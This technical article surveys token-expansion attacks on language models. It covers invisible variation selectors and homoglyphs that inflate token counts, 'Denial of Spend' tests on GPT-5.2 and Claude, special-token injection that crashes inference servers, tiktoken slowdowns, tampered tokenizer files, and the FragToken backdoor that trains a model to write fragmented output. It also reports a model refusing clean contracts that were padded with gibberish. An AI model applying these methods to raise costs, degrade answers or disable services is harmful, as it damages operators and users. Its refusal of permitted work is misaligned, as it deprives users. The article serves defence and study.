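|---|---|---|---|
| Selectors from U+E0100 | 4 | 4 | usually invisible |
| Selectors from U+FE00 | 3 | 3 | usually invisible |
| Zero-width joiner, U+200D | 3 | 3 | usually invisible |
| Tag characters | 4 | 4 | usually invisible |
| Common accents, U+0300 to U+036F | 2 | 2 | a growing stack of marks |

The zero-width joiner, used in the family emoji, originally controlled how letters join in scripts such as Arabic. Software may ignore it and show the emoji separately. If an attacker links a thousand emoji that no font can draw as one picture, the reader sees a long row of emoji. A run of joiners without emoji between them stays invisible, but the joiner is common in ordinary emoji, so tokenizers are more likely to have merged its bytes into fewer tokens. The proposal by Freytag and colleagues also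 treats two joiners in a row as misplaced.

Tag characters are invisible copies of the letters, digits and punctuation marks on an English keyboard. Unicode introduced them to mark the language of a text and later discouraged that use. A few flag emoji, such as the flag of Scotland, still need them. Yeung (2026), in *Tokenization Attacks on LLMs*, found that DeepSeek's tokenizer turns each tag character into three or four tokens, depending on whether it can merge the last two bytes into one token. In Yeung's example, nearly all the characters begin with the same two tokens, one for each of the bytes F3 and A0. The four-byte variation selectors begin with the same two bytes, so DeepSeek's tokenizer probably needs a similar number of tokens for them. Yeung also shows DeepSeek's chat service responding to a message written in tag characters, so the characters reached the model.

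Stacked accents, known online as "Zalgo" text, are the oldest of these tricks. Dozens of marks spill over the lines above and below, which makes them easy to notice. Each common accent produces at most two tokens, so filling a million-token window would take at least 500,000 of them.

Unicode also has an optional rule, the Stream-Safe Text Format, that allows no more than 30 accents in a row. The rule applies only to marks that normalisation may reorder. Normalisation does not reorder variation selectors, so a program that enforces the rule can still let through an emoji with 250,000 of them.

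### How the attack got its names

Butler listed two possible abuses of the encoding: getting data past human reviewers, and marking copies of a text to trace leaks. Neither involved wasting tokens. That idea followed on 16 February 2025, eight days after Butler's post, when Renee Gagnon published *Black Box Emoji Fix* as a defensive publication, a disclosure meant to stop others from patenting the method. Gagnon wrote of "token explosion" attacks and proposed filtering text before it reaches a language model by running the tokenizer on each visible character and replacing any that produced too many tokens.

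Felix called the attack "token bombing", a name picked up from a post on Twitter, and pointed out that a single emoji could cost money and use up space in the context window. A public web tool for testing language models uses the name "tokenade", apparently from "token" and "grenade", for dense blocks of emoji and zero-width characters. The tool's makers warn that its output can crash user interfaces as well as degrade a model's performance. People may therefore notice an oversized emoji when the program displaying it freezes.

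Zilberman (2025) used the term "token expansion" in *Unicode Exploits Are Compromising Application Security*, an April article from the security company Prompt Security. The article links the attack to "unbounded consumption", a category in the list of ten major risks for applications built on language models published by the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). Neither Felix nor Zilberman reports token counts or a test against a running model, so their articles explain the idea but don't show how much damage it does.

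The emoji is already a string of thousands of code points when it arrives, and nothing expands inside the model. Zilberman's explanation also makes the common mistake of describing a single token that expands into many once the model processes it. If that were true, no check on the input could predict how many tokens the model would have to process. But because all the code points are present from the start, a program can measure the text in bytes, or run the tokenizer on it, and reject it before it reaches the model.

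## Readable text that costs several times more

An attacker can spread extra tokens through a document that the recipient has to process, such as a contract, by replacing ordinary letters with look-alikes or inserting invisible characters between them. A person still reads the same words, but the tokenizer produces several times as many tokens. A program can't discard the contract the way it can delete an emoji with thousands of selectors attached, because the contract contains text the recipient needs.

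### Sponge examples

The idea is older than ChatGPT. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, searched for inputs that make a neural network use as much time and energy as possible while the length of the input stays the same. They illustrated the tokenizer's part in this with the word "Athazagoraphobia", the fear of being forgotten:

| Text (16 characters each) | Tokens |
|---|---|
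| Athazagoraphobia | 4 |
| Athazagoraphpbia | 7 |
| A/h/z/g/r/p/p/i/ | 16 |

A single typing error nearly doubles the token count, because the tokenizer has no long token that matches the misspelt ending. The third text reaches the maximum of one token per byte. All three texts use only plain keyboard characters, so the attack doesn't need special Unicode.

Shumailov and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find such inputs automatically. It starts with random strings, measures how much energy or time each one takes to process, keeps the tenth that take the most, and combines and alters these to make the next generation. Backslashes soon appeared in the strings, splitting words into more tokens. The next table shows how much energy a graphics processor used for random strings and for the best inputs found, compared with ordinary text of the same length.

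| Task | Input size | Random strings | Sponge examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable English | 50 | 1.9 times | 2.1 times |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 50 | 2.0 times | 2.2 times |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 50 | 13.5 times | 26.6 times |
| Translating English into German | 15 | 1.6 times | 27.8 times |

On the first two tasks, randomly typed text took almost as much computation as inputs found by a long search. Translation is different because sponge examples also make the model produce longer output, and every additional output token requires another pass through the model. The paper's best-known result, a 50-character input that slowed Microsoft's Azure translator from one millisecond to six seconds, was largely due to longer output, since some of the translations ran to thousands of characters.

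These figures come from a 2021 revision. In the first version, Shumailov and colleagues reported up to 200 times as much energy, partly because they also tested longer inputs.

Later researchers applied the idea to other kinds of network. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2026) describes attacks on networks designed for battery-powered sensors. The attacks raised the networks' workload by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 while leaving at least 98% of the classifications unchanged. Raptis and Stratigopoulos count an attack as successful only if the network still gives the same answer, because owners have no reason to look for a fault in a device that works normally. Look-alike letters can also increase a language model's workload without changing its answer.

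### How one letter breaks a word

We can see what a look-alike letter does by applying the three merges of the first section's small tokenizer to the word "the" with a space in front. The Cyrillic letter е (U+0435) looks like the Latin e, but in UTF-8 it takes two bytes, D0 B5, instead of one, 65. The letters ŧ (U+0167) and ɦ (U+0266) also take two bytes each, though they resemble t and h less closely.

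| Word | After t + h | After th + e | After ␣ + the | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ␣the, all Latin | ␣ th e | ␣ the | ␣the | 1 |
| ␣thе, with Cyrillic е | ␣ th D0 B5 | no change | no change | 4 |
| ␣ŧɦе, all letters replaced | ␣ C5 A7 C9 A6 D0 B5 | no change | no change | 7 |

Replacing one letter adds only one byte to the word, but it blocks every merge that depends on that letter. Most of the extra tokens come from these lost merges.

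In *Your LLM reads Unicode codepoints, not glyphs. That's an attack surface*, the developer paultendo gives the example of "assumes", which is normally a single token. Replacing the first letter with a Cyrillic а makes the word eight bytes long, and no merge covers all of it. According to paultendo, the word then splits into byte-level pieces, but that is probably too strong. Cyrillic а is one of the most common letters in Russian, and tokenizers that handle Russian well have a token for it. They would also keep some of the remaining Latin letters together, so the word would more likely become three or four tokens than eight.

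An attacker therefore has to trade token count against how closely the characters resemble Latin letters. The Cyrillic letters а, е, о, р and с look the same as Latin letters in dozens of fonts, but they take at most two tokens each and often only one. Rarer characters can take three or four, but many have hooks or strokes that a reader may notice. Unicode normalisation does not remove either kind, because it treats Cyrillic а and Latin a as different letters.

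Replacing a small share of the letters can affect a large share of the tokens. If an attacker replaces 10% of the characters at random, a token that covers n characters has a 1 − 0.9ⁿ chance of being hit at least once. This is 34% for four characters and 52% for seven. *SilverSpeak* (Creo and Pudasaini, 2024) reports a stronger effect in an example text, where changing 10% of the characters changed their tokenization 70% of the time. This figure describes only one text, although paultendo quotes it as a general measurement in the companion post. It also measures how many tokens change, not how many are added.

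### The "Denial of Spend" tests

*The new DDoS*, published by paultendo in February 2026, reports the most detailed test of look-alike letters on commercial models. The test was originally meant to find out whether an attacker could alter a contract so that a model reviewing it would miss a clause but a person would notice nothing. The models read the altered contracts correctly, but their input cost more. The post calls this "Denial of Spend", an attack that raises the cost of a service without making it worse.

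The tests used more than 130 calls to four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-instant, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. There were three invented documents, namely a software licence, a consulting agreement and discharge instructions for a heart patient. For the contracts, the models had to summarise each clause, list those that created financial risk and name the terms responsible. The post groups its tests into eight types:

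| Test | What changed | Result for GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted substitution | 3 letters in key legal terms | Both found all 23 clauses |
| Heavy substitution | 12 letters in key legal terms | Both found all 23 clauses |
| Unlisted look-alikes | Letters missing from Unicode's list of look-alikes | Both found all 23 clauses |
| Padding | Gibberish before and after the contract | GPT-5.2 unaffected, Sonnet refused every time |
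| Meaning reversal | 16 words, such as "not" and "without" | Both read every word correctly |
| Flood | About 57% of lowercase letters | Both read the key clause correctly |
| Tampering question | The prompt, which asked about manipulation | Both detected the substitutions |
| Medical text | 28 uses of "not", or 54% of lowercase letters | Both read every "not" correctly |

For the flood, paultendo replaced 14 of the 26 lowercase letters with similar-looking characters. The clause "shall not be limited to the total fees paid" became "ᵴɦaꟾꟾ пoŧ 𐑇e ꟾİmİŧeꝱ ŧo ŧɦe ŧoŧaꟾ ƭeeᵴ ᶈaİꝱ". The original has 43 bytes and nine common words, so it probably takes nine tokens. The altered clause has 77 bytes and can take up to 77 tokens. Its size in bytes less than doubles, but its token count could rise more than eightfold.

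The increase for the whole contract was smaller, because tokenizers still merge some of the replacement characters and the models' instructions stayed in plain English:

| Version of the contract | GPT-5.2 input tokens | Sonnet 4.6 input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 881 | 975 |
| 16 words altered | 961 (+9.1%) | 1,070 (+9.7%) |
| About 57% of lowercase letters replaced | 4,567 (+418%) | 5,209 (+434%) |

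In the lightly altered version, each of the 16 words added about five tokens for GPT-5.2 and six for Sonnet. An attacker who wants a large increase has to change most of the document.

Even at 5.2 times the tokens, an attacker still needs a document that would be about 190,000 tokens in clean English, or roughly 770,000 characters, to fill a million-token window. But a flooded document passes any limit on visible characters that the original passes, and the recipient has a reason to process it, unlike an oversized emoji.

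#### Refusals

When paultendo put blocks of gibberish made of look-alike letters before and after a contract, Sonnet refused to analyse the document in every run, even when the contract itself was clean. paultendo attributes this to Sonnet's safety filters. An attacker could hide such text in a web page by making it tiny or white on a white background, and so stop a review without visibly changing the document.

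GPT-5.2 analysed the padded contracts as well as the clean ones. Haiku found an average of 6.8 of the 23 clauses in the padded contract and 10 in the clean one. But it found 13.2 when the contract had both padding and 12 altered letters, so the drop to 6.8 may be due to chance. The refusals are a clearer result, although they come from one model that Anthropic has since replaced. They also do not depend on the number of tokens, because Sonnet analysed the flooded contract, which used more than five times as many tokens as the original.

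#### How far the results reach

One person ran the tests and published the code, documents and raw results. The documents are short and synthetic; the main contract has 95 lines, while a real one may have more than 100 pages. Most results come from three to five runs per version. The settings made each model's answers nearly deterministic, so repeated runs add less evidence than the same number of different documents would. The post gives no separate results for GPT-5.2-instant.

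With so few runs, a real loss of a few percent could easily go unnoticed. Sonnet named an average of 26.2 of 30 risk terms in the clean contract, 22.0 when three letters differed and 28.0 when twelve did. The drop to 22.0 is probably noise, since the more heavily altered version scored best.

The comprehension tests were also easier than they may look. A model can guess some unreadable words from context, such as the one in "shall … be limited", which is almost certainly "not". It could not guess a person's name or an amount of money this way, but the flood left capital letters and digits unchanged, so the most important details in a contract stayed legible.

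The flood is also easier to notice than the post suggests. The post describes the altered letters as pixel-identical to the originals, but it matched them only in Apple's Geneva font. In most other fonts, a reader would notice the altered clause at once. This matters less if no person sees the document before it reaches the model.

The fivefold increase in the post's title applies only to the cost of input. The answer adds a cost that does not grow with the number of input tokens. For the models in the first section's price table, an output token costs five times as much as an input token. If GPT-5.2 had the same price ratio and wrote a 1,000-token review, the clean contract would cost as much as 881 + 5,000 = 5,881 input tokens. The flooded one would cost as much as 4,567 + 5,000 = 9,567 input tokens, about 1.6 times the cost of the clean one. The increase approaches fivefold only when the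 document is much longer than the answer, as with a 100-page contract and a one-page summary.

The models have since changed, and their successors may have different tokenizers and refuse different inputs. But look-alike letters break learned merges in any tokenizer that does not first convert them to ordinary letters.

### An invisible character after every letter

An attacker can also keep the original letters and separate them with variation selectors, the invisible code points from the emoji attack. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues developed this method to protect online exams against cheating (*On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, 2025). The question looks normal to a student, but copying it into a chatbot also copies the selectors. The researchers inserted one, two or three randomly chosen selectors after every character, including spaces and punctuation.

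They describe "the" as six tokens when one selector follows each letter, counting one token for each letter and one for each selector. But as the previous section showed, the tokenizers of GPT-4 and Llama 2 use four tokens for most selectors, so the same word could take 15 tokens. The table gives both counts.

| Selectors after each letter | Code points in "the" | Tokens, at one per selector | Tokens, at four per selector |
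|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 15 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 27 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 39 |

At the usual four characters per token, a longer English text would take 8 to 20 times as many tokens with one selector per character, and 16 to 52 times as many with three. Both increases are well above the fivefold one from look-alike letters. The text still looks normal in any font that hides the selectors.

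Zhuo and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "Thinking" marks a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

| Model | No selectors | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 82.2 | 61.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.4 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 36.6 |
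| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The five models' scores differ much more than on the clean problems, where all five score above 93%. Within each family, larger models did better than smaller ones. On 100 programming problems from a Chinese contest site, DeepSeek-Reasoner's score fell from 60.8 to 40.8 with three selectors per character. As a defence against cheating, the method would stop a student with a weak model but only slightly hinder one with a strong model.

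Some of the loss is easy to reverse. With thinking turned off, Qwen3-30B solved 43.4% of the problems when each character had one selector. Telling it to remove the meaningless characters before solving each problem raised this to 66.0%, and showing it one worked example raised it to 78.8%. With three selectors per character, it solved only 8.5% even with the example.

### Token count and comprehension

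The look-alike tests found no clear loss of comprehension at five times the tokens, while adding one selector per character substantially cut most models' accuracy. The two studies used different models and tasks, but a further experiment by Zhuo and colleagues helps to explain the difference. They gave models the clean mathematics problems with nothing added but every character as a separate token, which makes English text about four times as long in tokens. Accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 93.0% for Qwen3-32B and from 93.6% to 88.3% for Llama 3.1 70B. Very small models lost more accuracy, with the smallest Qwen3 model falling from 58.9% to 24.0%.

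Larger models can therefore work out a broken-up word from its characters. Most of the drop in accuracy comes from the meaningless selectors inserted between those characters, and their variety matters more than their number. When Zhuo and colleagues used the same selector throughout, Qwen3-30B still solved 67.1% of the problems, compared with about 2% when they drew from all 256. Varying the number of selectors per character between zero and two also lowered accuracy more than always inserting one, although the average was the same.

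In one case, more tokens improved comprehension. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted a visible letter A after every character, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell to 3.2%, far below its result with one selector. The tokenizer had merged many of the added letters with their neighbours, producing fewer but misleading tokens. When they forced it to keep every character separate, the anomaly disappeared.

Longer text makes the noise harder to ignore. Zhuo and colleagues put an irrelevant story of up to about 200 words before each problem. The story made no difference on clean text. When a selector followed every character in the story and problem, the longest story lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 57.5% to 22.3% with thinking, and from 43.4% to 5.2% without. A long contract full of selectors may therefore be harder for a model to read than these short problems suggest.

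*Antares-Smaug* (2026) seems to contradict the view that token count is not the main cause. It compares 16 kinds of character change on three models and finds that the changes which add the most tokens also lose the most correct answers. The rank correlation is between 0.93 and 0.96, where 1 would mean that the two orders match exactly. For one fine-tuned model, the losses were:

| Change | Correct answers lost |
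|---|---|
| Zero-width space after every character | 72% |
| Cyrillic look-alike for every letter that has one | 57% |
| Variation selectors after 30% of characters | 54% |
| Greek look-alikes for 30% of letters | 11.8% |
| Cyrillic look-alikes for 10% of letters | 5.7% |

A change that adds many tokens usually also disturbs more of the text, so the correlation cannot separate their effects. The same study offers a better comparison, in which harmless standard text was added after the input. Adding 100 words eliminated 17% of the correct answers and adding 300 words eliminated 16%, so tripling the added text made almost no difference. The 57% loss from Cyrillic letters still shows that the results for GPT-5.2 and Sonnet do not apply to every model. An operator that uses a small fine-tuned model to save money may get wrong answers as well as a larger bill.

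Software that depends on exact spelling is more vulnerable to look-alike letters than a large language model is. Creo and Pudasaini tested seven detectors of machine-written text, which mostly rely on the statistics of tokens. Replacing every letter that had a look-alike lowered the detectors' average score from 0.64 to −0.01, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. In the companion post, paultendo cites a similar result by Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov for automated trading. After they put Cyrillic letters into news headlines, FinBERT, a language model for financial text, failed to match 99.1% of the headlines to the right company's shares.

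## When the software, not the text, does the expanding

A token-expansion attack only requires the attacker to send text, which the victim's tokenizer processes as its developers intended. Several other problems also produce unexpected tokens or overload a server, but the software causes them. Some require the attacker to tamper with the tokenizer or the model beforehand.

| Problem | What the attacker must control | Effect |
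|---|---|---|
| Token-expansion attack | a text | more input tokens |
| Slow placeholder expansion | a request to a model that accepts images or audio | slower preparation of the input |
| Special tokens in user text | a text | a server crash |
| Slow tokenizing | a text | slower token counting |
| Altered tokenizer | the tokenizer's files | more input tokens for every text |
| Tampered model | the model's training | more output tokens for every answer |

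### Placeholders for images and audio

A model's vocabulary also contains special tokens, which mark the structure of the input, such as the point where a user's message begins. In models that accept images or audio, some special tokens are placeholders. When a user attaches a picture, the software inserts a placeholder where the picture belongs. The server later replaces it with as many tokens as the picture needs, often hundreds. This expansion is intentional, but a program that counts tokens before the replacement undercounts them.

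In vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models on servers, the replacement itself was slow. MITRE's *CVE-2025-46560* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in how vLLM prepared input for phi4mm, a Microsoft model that accepts images and audio. Preparation time grew with the square of the input's length. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-46560* (2025) attributes this to an inefficient way of joining lists.

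Such code typically copies everything it has assembled so far each time it adds a piece. If each of k placeholders becomes r tokens, it copies r + 2r + … + kr tokens, or r × k(k + 1)/2. With 100 tokens per placeholder, the numbers are:

| Placeholders | Tokens in the finished input | Tokens copied along the way |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 5,500 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 505,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 50,050,000 |

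The model receives the same number of tokens as it would from efficient code, so the flaw wastes only the server's time. MITRE rates it medium, with a score of 6.5 out of 10, because an attacker could block the service but not read or change data. According to OpenCVE, the attacker needed basic access rights, and version 0.8.5 of vLLM fixed the flaw. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2022* (2026), a later entry for the same flaw, describes it as "critical" but gives it the same medium score.

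### Special tokens in a user's text

Only the software should insert special tokens, but each one also has a written form, and many tokenizers recognise that form when a user types it. Willison reported on his blog that in 2024 Karpathy compared this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field that expects ordinary text, such as a name.

*Token Injection*, which Ding, Xu and colleagues presented at the security conference Black Hat Europe in 2025, showed that such text can crash servers. They sent messages that contained placeholders for images or videos, with no media attached. vLLM counted the video placeholders and tried to look up the dimensions of that many videos. The lookup failed, and the whole server stopped after a single request. With NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, the first request left the server in a faulty state and the second crashed it. Ollama, a program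 for running models on one's own computer, crashed after trying to read memory it should not have accessed.

A single server may handle requests from hundreds of users, so one message can interrupt the service for all of them. Ding and colleagues also reproduced the problem on commercial platforms, including Microsoft Azure and Google's Vertex AI. They reported their findings in July and August 2025, and they list fixes by Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and vLLM. The developers of Ollama and three other programs, including TensorRT-LLM, had not responded by the time of the talk. Meta classified the problem as "Self-DoS", presumably because it thought users could only interrupt their own service. Ding and colleagues used automated tests to look for a way to read or change other users' conversations, but found none.

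A few words are enough to cause these crashes, so a length limit offers no protection. To prevent them, the server has to treat special tokens in a user's message as ordinary characters. Hugging Face's software has a setting for this, but Ding and colleagues found that almost no open model uses it and that servers fail to start when it is on.

### Tokenizers that slow down on unusual text

Many programs count a text's tokens before sending it to a model, to check that it fits. For OpenAI's models, they often use tiktoken, the company's free tokenizer library. Willison (2024), in *A warning about tiktoken, BPE, and OpenAI models*, reported Tom MacWright's discovery that the library's running time grew faster than the length of the input. A string of 100,000 characters could block a server, so an attacker could overload the check meant to keep oversized inputs out. Willison advised developers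 to cut texts to a maximum number of characters before counting tokens.

The source code in openSUSE's *File tiktoken-0.12.0.obscpio of Package python-tiktoken* explains the slowdown. The library first splits the text into word-like pieces. If a piece is not a token already, the library processes it as follows:

1. Treat each byte of the piece as a separate part.
2. Search the whole list of parts for the neighbouring pair that the tokenizer should merge first.
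3. Merge that pair, which leaves one part fewer.
4. Go back to step 2, until no pair can merge.

According to a comment in the code, the work is proportional to m × n for n parts and m merges. The developers accepted this because most pieces are very short, and a simple list handles short pieces faster than a more elaborate method does.

For a five-letter word, the library checks at most 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 14 parts, so a text of 100,000 letters made up of such words takes at most 280,000 checks. But if the 100,000 letters form one unbroken piece that ends up as 12,500 tokens of eight letters each, the library performs 87,500 merges on a list that averages about 56,000 parts, which takes about 4.9 billion checks.

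Jiang and Gong (2026), in *Incremental BPE Tokenization*, confirmed the slowdown by testing the library on longer and longer strings of the letter "a", up to very large lengths. Its speed fell as it would if processing time grew with the square of the input length. With the o200k_base tokenizer, long inputs instead caused an error while the library was splitting the text into pieces.

Ordinary Chinese text had a milder form of the problem, because Chinese has no spaces between words and tends to produce longer pieces. Jiang and Gong's replacement for tiktoken's merging method tokenized Chinese text 1.59 times as fast on cl100k_base, but English slightly more slowly. The developers' choice of a simple list was therefore reasonable for English, but not for text from an attacker.

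Other libraries avoid the worst case. GitHub's *So many tokens, so little time* explains that Hugging Face's library keeps the possible merges in sorted order, so its running time grows only slightly faster than the length of the text. GitHub wrote a tokenizer whose running time grows in proportion to the length, partly because its coding assistant Copilot processes billions of files from untrusted users.

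Tiktoken is slowest on texts that need many merges, and because every merge reduces the token count, these are not the texts that produce the most tokens. A long run of the letter a, for example, can block the counting step even though it produces few tokens. A text that reaches the maximum of one token per byte allows no merges, so the library finishes after checking the list once. An emoji with thousands of selectors is also quick to count, but it takes a lot of computation to process.

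OpenAI has since changed the library. Version 0.13.0 alters byte-pair encoding "to fix performance on unusual input", according to the list of changes quoted in GitHub's *chore(deps): update tiktoken requirement from >=0.7 to >=0.13.0* (2026), an automatic update notice from May. The list gives no timings, and Jiang and Gong tested an earlier version. The latest version dates from August 2026 (Jain, *tiktoken 0.14.0*, 2026). Programs that still use version 0.12.0 or older remain exposed.

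### Altered tokenizer files

A company that runs an open model on its own servers downloads the tokenizer with the model, usually as a few text files. If someone has removed merges from these files, ordinary text splits into more tokens. *When Tokenizers Drift*, Verma and Zhang's article for the security company Trend Micro, gives the example of "New York City!", which normally takes four tokens but takes 14 without merges, one for each byte.

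An attacker could alter the files in a copy of a popular model, upload it to a public site and wait for others to download it. An engineer can accidentally cause the same problem by copying a tokenizer from another project. In either case, users send the model ordinary text, so a filter for unusual characters finds nothing.

Verma and Zhang altered the tokenizer merge rules of five small models related to GPT-2 or similar to it in size, then ran the same short English, Hindi and Chinese sentences through the original and altered versions. They did not publish the exact change. The last column shows the increase in 95th-percentile tokenizing time.

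| Model | Tokens per character, original | Tokens per character, altered | Increase in tokens | Increase in tokenizing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.321 | 0.681 | 112% | 23% |
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.321 | 0.641 | 100% | 25% |
| OPT-125M | 0.321 | 0.731 | 128% | 10% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 0.321 | 0.671 | 109% | 8% |
| Tiny-GPT-2 | 0.321 | 0.704 | 119% | 40% |

The number of tokens roughly doubled. With GPT-2's altered tokenizer, a 4,000-token window held about 5,900 characters of English instead of 12,500. Verma and Zhang also report that token counts rose by a larger percentage for Chinese and Hindi than for English, but their GPT-2 figures contradict this for Hindi. The increase was 114% for Chinese, 112% for English and 75% for Hindi, which already used many tokens.

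They estimate that, at $8 per million tokens, the cost of 1,000 requests of 1,500 characters each would rise from $3.85 to $8.17 with GPT-2's altered tokenizer. But a company that pays a provider such as OpenAI by the token would not see this increase, because the provider tokenizes the text with its own files. The burden falls on whoever runs the altered tokenizer, mostly as extra computing time.

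The article also assumes that the model still answers normally, but it gives no accuracy measurements. The assumption is plausible for large models, because they coped well with text split into single characters in the experiment by Zhuo and colleagues. Very small models did not, so a company might notice a small model's altered tokenizer from the bad answers before it noticed the cost.

Verma and Zhang recommend storing a checksum of each tokenizer file, a short code that changes whenever the file does. This detects later changes, but not a file that was already altered when the company downloaded it. To detect that, the company can compare the checksum with the original developer's version, or tokenize a fixed set of sentences and check whether the token count is unusually high. Verma and Zhang suggest alerting the company when the ratio of tokens to characters drifts by more than 10% to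 15%.

### A model that writes in smaller pieces

An attacker can also leave the tokenizer alone and train the model to write its answers in more tokens. This works because several sequences of tokens can stand for the same text. The first section's small tokenizer has tokens for each single byte and for "th", "the" and "␣the", so it can represent the word "the" with a space in front in four ways:

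| Sequence | Tokens |
|---|---|
| ␣the | 1 |
| ␣ + the | 2 |
| ␣ + th + e | 3 |
| ␣ + t + h + e | 4 |

When the tokenizer encodes text, it applies every merge it can and always produces the first sequence. When it turns a model's output back into text, it only joins the bytes of the tokens, so all four sequences look the same to the reader. A model can output any of them, but it nearly always outputs the shortest because the tokenizer encoded its training text.

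In *FragToken*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose longer token sequences. In their scenario, a contractor hired to adapt a company's model tampers with it before delivery, and the company then runs it on its own servers. Every answer costs the company more to produce, even though the users are honest and the answers look normal.

Simply training a model to use the smallest possible tokens did too much damage. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 4.11 times as many tokens as necessary, but its accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems fell from 84.5% to 58.0%. Wang and colleagues therefore prepared the training text more carefully:

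1. Let the original model answer a set of ordinary questions, so that the wording is already familiar to it.
2. Split each answer into the smallest tokens the tokenizer allows, which gave 4.55 times as many tokens on average.
3. Merge tokens again in the tokenizer's usual order until about half of the increase is gone.
4. Train the model on the result.

If full splitting multiplies an answer's token count by R, the target multiplier is 1 + (R − 1)/2, kept between 2 and 5. For the average answer, the target is about 2.78, so 100 tokens become about 278. The order of the merges also matters. When Wang and colleagues merged tokens at random instead, Llama's average accuracy was almost three percentage points lower at nearly the same token count.

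The next table compares the original models with the tampered ones. The averages also include a test of everyday physical knowledge and one of school science.

| Model | Output tokens, compared with the shortest form | Average accuracy, original → tampered | Maths accuracy, original → tampered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.46 times | 81.9% → 80.4% | 84.5% → 78.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.99 times | 68.7% → 75.4% | 81.7% → 78.7% |
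| Falcon3 7B | 2.09 times | 83.6% → 82.1% | 88.7% → 83.9% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 2.23 times | 82.3% → 81.6% | 79.9% → 74.7% |

Wang and colleagues call the loss of accuracy minor, which is true of the averages. But every model lost between three and six percentage points on maths, which a company might notice if it tested the model before using it. OLMo's higher average comes mainly from the science test, where its score rose from 50.6% to 71.2%.

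On 50 everyday questions, a tampered model produced 2.56 times as many tokens as the original and took 2.44 times as long, although its visible answers were about 10% shorter. The tampered model was slow for every user, while most other attacks on output length affect only the attacker's own requests. With attack requests making up a tenth of the traffic, the strongest alternative Wang and colleagues tested raised the total time to 1.88 times normal, and most of the others barely changed it.

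Wang and colleagues also ran five detectors on the 50 questions and answers. 18% of the tampered model's answers set off at least one detector, compared with 22% of the original's, so the alarms did not help tell the two apart. The detectors look for strange prompts and repetitive output, and this attack involves neither. A more direct test is to tokenize the finished answer again and compare that count with the number of tokens the model generated. The ratio of generated tokens to re-tokenized ones was 1.00 for the original models and averaged about two or more for the tampered ones. Wang and colleagues use this ratio to measure their attack's success, but none of the five detectors checks it.

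## What a filled context window does to an agent

The oversized text does not have to come from the agent's user. Imagine an agent that sorts a company's email. A stranger writes to the company and ends the message with a smiley followed by 25,000 four-byte variation selectors. The message looks normal, but the selectors can become 100,000 tokens. If the mail software leaves them in place, they reach the model as follows:

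1. The model requests the new messages.
2. The email tool returns them, selectors included.
3. The agent program shortens the result if it is over a set limit.
4. The program adds the result to the conversation history.
5. The program sends the whole history to the model, and does so again at every later step.

A web page, shared document or file name can carry the same text. Most Linux file systems limit a file name to 255 bytes, and therefore to 255 tokens, but listing a downloaded project with 1,000 names of that length could still produce 255,000 tokens.

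Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Clawdrain*, describe the last two steps in OpenClaw, an agent that people extend with add-ons called skills. Their attack uses a malicious skill, rather than unusual characters, to make the agent repeat pointless verification steps. But they also note that OpenClaw puts the instruction file of every enabled skill into every request, even if the agent never uses the skill. Expanded text in such a file would take up part of the context window from the start of each session.

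### Limits that count the wrong unit

The limit in step 3 is the agent's main protection. Developers usually want to limit tokens, but an exact count requires the model's own tokenizer. Many programs therefore measure the text's length and assume four characters per token. On that assumption, a limit of 100,000 characters allows 25,000 tokens. The true maximum depends on what the program counts as a character:

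| Unit counted | English text | Worst case | How the worst case arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTF-8 bytes | 25,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | one token per byte |
| UTF-16 units, four-byte characters | 25,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens | 50,000 characters of four tokens each |
| UTF-16 units, three-byte characters | 25,000 tokens | 300,000 tokens | 100,000 characters of three tokens each |
| Code points | 25,000 tokens | 400,000 tokens | 100,000 characters of four tokens each |
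| Visible characters | 25,000 tokens | no limit | any number of code points in one character |

A limit in code points can therefore let through 16 times as many tokens as the developer intended.

Ordinary text can also contain more tokens than its length suggests. According to a comment in open-agent-tools-coder's *Source code for oats.core.tokens*, program code has about 2.5 characters per token. The agent used to estimate tokens by dividing the number of characters by four, and the real input routinely exceeded the estimate by 10% to 30%. It now uses OpenAI's cl100k_base tokenizer where it is available, even for Claude, which has a different tokenizer.

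The same formula can also give different protection in different programming languages. VT Code's *vtcode-commons 0.99.2* contains a function that, according to its comment, estimates one token for every four characters. The function is in Rust, where a string's length is its number of bytes, so its estimate is at most four times too low. The Python library ractogateway also divides the length by four by default, but Python counts code points, so its estimate can be 16 times too low.

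### How agent tools limit tool output

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses different limits for different tools. Anthropic's *Claude Code settings* describes a character limit on shell command output, beyond which the program cuts out the middle. The default is 30,000 characters, and users can raise it to 150,000, according to *Execution Environment*, an unofficial reference page.

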